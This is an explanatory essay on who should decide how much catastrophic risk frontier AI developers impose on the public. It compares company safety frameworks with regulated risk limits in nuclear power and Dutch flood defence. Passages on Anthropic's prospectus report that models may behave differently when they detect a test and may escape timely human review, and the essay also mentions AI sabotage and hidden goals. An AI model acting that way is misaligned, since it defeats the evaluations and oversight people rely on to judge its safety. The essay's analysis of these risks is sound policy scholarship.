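# Should private AI developers decide how much risk the public bears?

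## What does it mean for a company to choose an acceptable level of public risk?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are *frontier developers*, meaning they train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models write software, help with research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help terrorists make a biological weapon or criminals attack critical infrastructure, and some researchers think future models could escape human control and do large-scale harm. Most of the people killed in such an event would have had no dealings with the company that built the model.

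Since September 2023, developers have published *safety frameworks*, which set out the severe risks a company tracks, the limits it sets and the safeguards each limit triggers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and described their purpose as keeping risk "at an acceptable level". In practice the company decides what counts as acceptable, because it writes the limits and judges whether a model meets them.

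A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk, measured by the likelihood and severity of harm, that a decision-maker is prepared to accept. A company can have one without writing it down. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it decides to train or release a model. In their example, it might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

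### From a test result to a signature

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. Its staff have chosen which harms to watch for and have written a *capability threshold* for each, which describes an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. For example, OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons covers a model that gives a novice with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat.

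The staff test for that ability by asking the model expert-level questions, and they may also run trials in which novices attempt a task with its help. They try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how well such tests predict harm outside the laboratory as an unsolved problem, partly because realistic trials are slow and expensive.

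If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, and guard the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) against theft. It may also choose a *restricted release*, which gives only selected users access to the model or some of its abilities. The staff then assess the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards. If they find it too high, they add more safeguards and assess again, or they withhold the model.

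AI developers may set out their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries have long used safety cases, and Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them for particular risks. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that the method suits a technology whose hazards nobody can list in full. Even a good safety case depends on first deciding how safe is safe enough.

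Finally, an executive or committee inside the company approves the release. Some of the risk may already exist by then, because companies often use their most advanced models internally first. Outsiders know much less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release.

Governments can supply evidence along the way. The UK's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI*) tests frontier models. Its American counterpart, *CAISI*, is a testing centre in the Commerce Department. It changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An institute of this kind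 can report that a model helps novices with a pathogen, but in the sequence above the company decides whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept.

Someone other than the company could choose the acceptable level of risk. An industry can run or fund a *self-regulatory body*, which sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without a public regulator above it. A public authority can formally accept a level that a company has proposed (*ratification*) or define the level itself, as Koessler and colleagues would prefer.

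### The same evidence and two answers

Suppose assessors agree that the residual risk of releasing a model is a 1 in 10,000 chance, each year, of an event that kills 100,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths a year.

Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 100,000 people. Company A tolerates a yearly chance of up to 1 in 1,000 for an event of that size. The model is well within that limit, so A may release it. Company B tolerates 1 in 100,000. The model's risk is ten times B's limit, so B must add safeguards or withhold the model. A's limit allows 100 expected deaths a year, and B's allows 1.

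A and B have read the same test reports and accepted the same estimate, so no further experiment would settle their disagreement. Better evidence might lower the estimate for this model to below 1 in 100,000, and then both would release it, but they would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable for the next one.

Setting a limit on public risk requires value judgments. Koessler and colleagues name three trade-offs behind any such limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and how to act under uncertainty. These trade-offs depend on older questions, such as how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations. The choice about uncertainty is a value judgment too, though it can look technical. A strict limit will sometimes keep a harmless and useful model off the market, and a lax one will sometimes allow the release of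 a dangerous model, so someone has to decide which mistake is worse and by how much.

Public authorities also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probability that regulators accept for accidents killing 1,000 people. The limits range from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this 100,000-fold gap may reflect differences between the activities.

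The figure of 10 expected deaths also leaves out how the deaths are spread over time. An activity that kills ten people every year has the same expected value, but families can seek compensation, investigators can study each death, and the operator can improve. In the worked example, almost every year passes with no deaths, and then one year brings 100,000. Hospitals could not cope with that many casualties at once, and the event could set off further harm, such as economic collapse or war, that a count of the immediate dead omits. There would also be no earlier, smaller accidents to learn from.

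Limits on individual risk do almost nothing to restrict a release that spreads its risk across the whole world. Ten expected deaths a year among eight billion people give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 800 million. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators use an individual limit of 1 in a million a year, so the release would be about 800 times below the limit. This is one reason regulators often set separate "societal" limits on accidents that kill many people at once.

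Some regulators tighten these limits faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear authority allows a probability of $10^{-5}/N^2$ a year for an accident that kills $10 \times N$ people. That is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. For 100,000 deaths, where $N$ is 10,000, the formula gives $10^{-13}$, and the release in the example would exceed that limit by a factor of a billion. This is a long extrapolation from a rule for nuclear plants, but it shows how much the limit depends on one's attitude to large accidents. Someone who counts every death the same could reject the stricter treatment of large accidents, because it sometimes allows more deaths overall in order to avoid many at once.

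A company's choice of baseline can also decide whether it may release a model, even if its risk limit stays the same. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what already exists, such as the risk from rivals' models. Suppose that models already on sale put the yearly chance of the event at 9 in 100,000, and that Company B's new model would raise it to 10 in 100,000, the same 1 in 10,000 as before. If B compares this with a world without such models, the whole 1 in 10,000 counts and it must hold back. But B may release the model if it counts only the 1 in 100,000 that the model adds to the risk from its rivals. If ten more companies reason the same way and each adds the same amount, they all stay within their limits, but the yearly chance doubles to 1 in 5,000.

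Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines, including human performance, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues fear a cruder version of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Whether the level is right, lawful, or the company's to choose

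Someone who objects to Company A's release may mean that a 1 in 1,000 risk is too high, that A has broken the law, or that the choice was never A's to make. People often confuse these complaints, but answering one does little to answer the others.

A man who stores fireworks in a terraced house may keep a safe quantity that local rules permit, but his neighbours can still object that he put their homes at risk without asking them. Showing them his fire extinguishers addresses the level of risk, which may not be their complaint. Conversely, a parliament with the right to limit fireworks can set a foolish limit.

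*Legitimacy*, in the sense that matters for AI developers, is the standing to make a decision that binds or endangers others. A developer can make such a decision well, or lawfully, without having that standing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that includes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Company A and Company B could both comply with that provision, since it leaves the choice of threshold to the developer. A critic may think the legislature has delegated the choice, which would give the company some standing borrowed from the legislature, or that it has merely failed to make the choice, which would leave the company with only the standing any firm has to run its business.

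### How political theorists test standing

Political theorists developed their tests of legitimacy for governments and international bodies. They distinguish between whether people believe an institution has the right to rule and whether it actually has that right. Surveys can measure what people believe, but showing that an institution has the right to rule requires an argument.

The theory fits companies imperfectly, because a developer that releases a model gives no orders and nobody has a duty to obey it. Ordinary firms and drivers also impose small risks on strangers every day without special authority. The theory is still relevant because people exposed to a catastrophic risk cannot escape it, much as citizens cannot easily leave a state.

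One test is whether the people affected have *authorised* the risk. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this kind of legitimacy "input-oriented", meaning that decisions are legitimate when they express the will of the people they govern, usually through elections. By this test, the 1 in 1,000 limit needs the agreement of the people who might be among the 100,000, or of their representatives. Buying a subscription doesn't count as that agreement, since most of the people at risk never bought one. OpenAI seems to accept something like this principle. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it writes that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", but it doesn't name a procedure for answering it.

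*Fair procedure* concerns how the decision is made. Those at risk should hear about it in advance and have a chance to respond, the decision-maker should give reasons, and nobody should be the judge in their own case. A company could do much of this without a vote by publishing its risk estimates and inviting objections. The last requirement would be the hardest to meet, because the company earns money if the risk is judged acceptable.

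*Good results* are the basis of what Scharpf called "output-oriented" legitimacy, under which decisions are legitimate when they serve the common welfare. The legitimacy of independent central banks rests largely on this kind of claim. Scharpf did not think good intentions or a lucky run were enough, and he looked for institutions that both solve problems and make it hard to abuse power. A track record is also nearly useless for judging the risk of rare catastrophes. A company running exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have a 99 per cent chance of ten years without the event, and one running at 1 in 100,000 would have a 99.99 per cent chance, so an observer could not tell the two apart after ten years without a catastrophe.

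*Accountability* means that someone outside the company can demand an explanation, judge it and impose a penalty. Courts, regulators and voters do this to varying degrees. A penalty afterwards is a poor substitute for a check beforehand when an event kills 100,000 people, because the company may not survive to pay and the people killed cannot be compensated.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, combined several of these tests in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which deals with bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They argued that an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, and keep to its own stated procedures and goals. Outsiders should also have reliable information and a way to contest the terms of accountability. Their standard requires less than full justice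 or full democracy, because the world may need institutions that have neither. But an institution loses its claim to legitimacy if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do substantially better. By this standard, a frontier developer's legitimacy in setting the limit on risk would depend partly on who else could set it, and how well.

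## Who sets the level today, and what do the companies' own policies say?

The leaders of each frontier developer decide how much risk to accept. The companies publish long descriptions of the model abilities that would worry them, but they say much less about how much danger they would tolerate from a model with those abilities.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to define the thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies still make the decision themselves after asking for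 input.

### What the companies say they will accept

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at Critical it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI does not say how low the probability of severe harm must be. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

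At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI applied this framework to Astra, an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It told the public within a day of reaching that conclusion. But OpenAI had also written the definition of Critical, run the internal tests and chosen what would follow from the results.

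When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, the company prepares a safety case, and a governance body inside Google judges whether it is adequate. The company doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be. Meta's February 2025 framework describes catastrophic scenarios, and Meta's staff judge whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. A leadership team approves the release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Meta also weighs the benefits when deciding how to release models below its highest threshold.

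xAI did publish numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. It also had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. These are limits on test scores, and they don't tell anyone how likely a catastrophe is. To get from one to the other, one would need to know how many dangerous people ask, how useful the answers are, and what happens when someone tries again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, a person who rephrased a request twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

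### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and supported every score with quotations and reasons. They took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

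Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. It would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a risk tolerance.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that outsiders could check. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily examine a tolerance that a company leaves unstated, and may not notice if the company later becomes more lenient.

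The frameworks also often left it unclear who had the final say or a veto, and most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The benchmark came from SaferAI's own earlier work, so a company could dispute that a young industry should meet it. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But no company did well on tolerance, so that result doesn't depend much on the weighting.

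Some laws now build on these documents. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also give the EU's AI Office a framework. Such rules give companies a reason to put as little as possible in the document the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and said that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's legal document is the weaker of its two and has no binding provisions on internal use of models.

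### Anthropic's earlier pledge and its replacement

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committing not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, it could deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or if the required safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, explains that the aim was partly to force companies to hurry, because a company that had declared a model unsafe without a certain safeguard would have a strong reason to build that safeguard in time.

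Anthropic replaced this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It has since revised the text several times, and this account follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July. The company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

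The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Ability that triggers the measures | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or better ones, including filters on dangerous requests and paid searches for weaknesses | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
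| Replacing the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that can resist most state hackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
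| Doubling the pace of AI progress, or replacing all of Anthropic's researchers | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, test models for hidden goals, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that even states, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Neither column contains a number, so whoever judges what counts as a "strong argument" or "significantly more likely" decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic promises least about some of the abilities that could do the most harm. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for new weapons. For AI that speeds up AI research, it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

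Anthropic also writes that the best way to implement the recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. It hopes that national regulators might eventually do this, and that auditors or standards bodies might do some of it sooner.

### What remains of the promise to pause

The current policy requires Anthropic to delay a model in two situations, both involving a *highly capable* model, its term for one that crosses the threshold in the table's last row. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with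 such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it does.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover, but it has no obligation to. The old promise would have mattered most in such a race, because a company that is far ahead, or surrounded by careful rivals, gives up less by waiting. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company has that freedom, so the statement adds nothing to what outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

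The old promise was also less absolute than Anthropic now suggests. The company describes its previous policy as a commitment to reach acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But Williams and colleagues show that from October 2024 the policy said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then call for US regulation. The 2023 original allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

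*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the rewrite qualified support. It argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Calvin counts it against Anthropic that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered him with a list of choices that had disadvantaged the company, including its support for California's Senate Bill 53, its aggressive filtering of biology questions and its decision to delay a model called Mythos. Those choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but they don't replace a rule, because outsiders can't tell from them what the company will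 do next time.

### Who signs at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In it, staff describe the threats, the safeguards and the absolute risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment and development.

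Anthropic's decision-makers tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after they have decided. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report, which is the company's strongest internal check, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds compared with its rivals.

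The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic does not have to ask the public or a regulator at any stage what level of risk they would accept. The 2023 version came closer to requiring this, because the company promised to use its emergency exception only "in consultation with governmental authorities". Under the present policy, if Anthropic relies on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it has to report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, but it does not have to consult a government before going ahead.

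Outside experts can criticise the decision but not block it. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval, shows them a nearly complete text, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In 2026 it also began giving some outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. A separate reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

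Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose contents it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met a goal on finding weaknesses in its filters about three months early, after comparing its automated system with its own reward scheme for outside testers. The report may be honest, but Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result, so outsiders have little way to tell.

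### When rivals become the baseline

According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six they name are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It promises to do so only if the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but it may still relax security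 for a model whose abilities don't differ much from those of public models with weaker security. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a disaster, which excludes any disaster that a rival's model would also enable.

The argument for these clauses is that a strict safeguard on one company's model may have serious drawbacks and protect nobody if terrorists can already get the same help from another company's model. That is reasonable, but a company has to establish three things before relying on it.

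To justify lowering its safeguards because of a rival, a company must know that the rival's model is as capable as its own. This is hard because companies struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The company must also know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, though rivals keep some of them secret. Finally, it must show that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that this will usually be true. Some harms grow with the number of people using a risky model, and a criminal may be able to combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either model would allow alone.

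Even if a company gets all of this right, small increases in risk can still add up across the industry, as they did for Company B and its rivals. The increases also get bigger if each developer's limit is a percentage of the risk that existing models already pose. With a limit of 5%, the first release may raise the risk from 100 to 105 and the second from 105 to 110.25, and fifteen such releases would more than double it. If every developer measured from the original 100, the second release would exceed the limit. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and many others lower theirs at the same time.

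OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't prevent this. If every company promised only to be a little safer than the least careful one, the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all of them.

Anthropic has adopted two partial remedies. When it assesses whether its models help people make new chemical and biological weapons, it compares them with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not change as rivals improve. It also promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total risk. Readers of its Risk Reports can then see the total rising but cannot stop it.

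### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus that describes its business and the risks to it. Anthropic's filings show how it applied its own policy when it could not be sure where it stood.

The question was whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress, one of the two ways to meet the threshold in the last row of the table. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which reviewed Anthropic's full report, calculated that the private figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

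*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had failed to notice one in the past. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It withheld forecasts that readers would need to check this judgement.

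Anthropic's safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before that last filing. In it, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's general direction rather than a single model. But Anthropic released the model without being sure of its assessment.

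Anthropic also warned investors that it may "lose visibility" over some of its processes as it uses Claude to speed up its work, until no person or group can easily understand and control them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, the company said that its models might develop faster than its safety and security measures, and that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in the Korea Times, adds from the prospectus that Claude may behave differently when it detects a test, and may act in ways that human reviewers can't assess in time to prevent a disaster. If so, passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe to release.

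Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic thinks any of this is likely. They do show that its leaders knew of these limits while continuing to develop and release models. Investors who read the warnings could decide not to buy the shares, but the rest of the public faces the same catastrophic risks and had no such choice.

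Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, but the company slowed down in some ways. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In the same announcement, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

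In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include waiting periods of this kind. He calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. He also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say in the essay what level of risk would change his mind.

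## Who sets tolerable risk in other dangerous industries?

Amodei's promise to stop leaves the judgment about safety with him and his colleagues. By contrast, Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, found that government agencies in those industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators of shipping and space flight also require or recommend specific limits.

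In the Netherlands, elected politicians vote on the tolerable level of risk, while in Britain officials chose it after asking for comments. Companies also influence the result more than this summary suggests.

### American nuclear power and the 0.1 per cent rule

In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power, and left the commission to decide what that meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later inherited the task. For about 25 years neither agency said how much risk remained at the plants it licensed. One reason, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, is that engineers had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. They relied instead on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection.

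In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Seven weeks later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider numerical safety goals. The committee's first draft, in October 1980, proposed an upper limit on each plant's risk and a lower goal to aim for, and it gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

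The industry made proposals too. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk of death of the person most exposed to it. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, argued that owners would often want more safety than the public would ask for, because an accident can ruin an expensive plant. But he accepted that this motive doesn't apply to features that protect the neighbours but not the plant, such as a containment building, and he wanted the NRC to write the rules for those.

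The NRC held two workshops in 1981 for people from industry, public-interest groups and universities. It published a draft policy for comment in February 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final one in August 1986. The policy's two qualitative goals are that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk" from nuclear plants, and that the risk to society should be no worse than that of other practical ways to generate electricity.

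A plant meets the goals if it stays within two limits. For the average person living within a mile, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the two rules together allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 400,000. That is a quarter of what the trade association had suggested. The comparison is rough because the association's figure applied to the most exposed person and the NRC's apply to averages, but it suggests that the public regulator chose a stricter number than the industry wanted.

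Consultation and review both loosened and tightened the policy. The 1983 version dropped a line saying that the risk to society should be as low as reasonably achievable. The final version measured average cancer risk within ten miles of a plant, instead of the 50 in the first draft. This made the rule harder to meet, because people farther away face less risk and bring down the average. Some people objected to the NRC defining acceptable risk at all, as in one comment listed in its public document archive.

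The goals have less force than a legal limit. The NRC's staff say the policy influences regulatory actions but is not a regulation, and the agency mainly uses it to judge whether its detailed rules are strict enough. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits for AI in a similar way, to help decide which model abilities should trigger safeguards.

The Scientist's *The NRC Puts Safety Second* also accused the agency of "resolute hostility to public participation" in its first decade. The article traced this to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose main job had been to promote nuclear power, an example of how a public body can have its own reasons to call a risk acceptable.

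### Britain's limits after the Sizewell inquiry

Britain's figures for tolerable risk came out of a planning dispute. From January 1983 to March 1985, Sir Frank Layfield heard arguments about a proposed nuclear reactor on the Suffolk coast, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. He concluded that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" and that people knew too little to form one. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable.

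Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in February 1988. The next month, a minister told the House of Lords that the document was a contribution to public discussion (Hansard, 1988). The revised edition (HSE, 1988) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it, whereas they accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is.

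Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limit for workers on the highest risk of death that any large group of workers there ordinarily accepted, about 1 in 1,000 a year. It set the limit for members of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large industrial plant. It saw no need for operators to spend more on safety once the risk was below about 1 in a million a year.

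This reasoning is weakest in its step from workers to neighbours. The fact that miners accept danger in return for wages does not show that a family living beside a reactor should accept a tenth as much danger without being paid. HSE recognised that people demand much lower risks when others impose them, but it had no calculation showing that ten was the right factor.

HSE published all the comments it received, and the numbers came up again at the next big inquiry, into a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000. In 1992 HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in general. Public argument changed the number, but officials still set it, and Parliament did not enact it. HSE left the larger question of whether nuclear power was worth its risks "for Parliament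 and the public".

### Dutch floods

The Netherlands goes further by putting its basic limit on flood risk in a statute. In 1953 a storm surge broke through the sea defences and killed 1,836 people. The government immediately appointed a commission, which proposed the water levels that dikes should withstand, and parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958. The standards for every ring of dikes became law in 1996, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (2014).

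Those standards covered water height but not how many people a flood would kill. The present law starts from the risk to each person living behind a dike. After the Dutch government posted a draft bill online for comment, the lower house of parliament passed it in July 2016, as the Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016) reports. The preamble to the act, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2016), names a yearly risk of death from flooding of no more than 1 in 100,000. Dikes have to meet stricter standards where a breach could kill large groups of people or do great economic damage.

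Politicians have also argued about whether the limit belongs in an act or a decree. Parliament was considering a broader planning act that would move flood standards from statute into a decree, which ministers can change more easily. To keep the most important number in the act itself, one member proposed a clause requiring the government to set its standards so that nobody's yearly risk exceeded 1 in 100,000 (Bisschop, 2015, *Amendement van het lid Bisschop*). According to PreventionWeb, the act now contains that basic level, and the limits for individual stretches of dike are in a decree. A decree published in Staatscourant (2025) changes several of those limits from January 2026.

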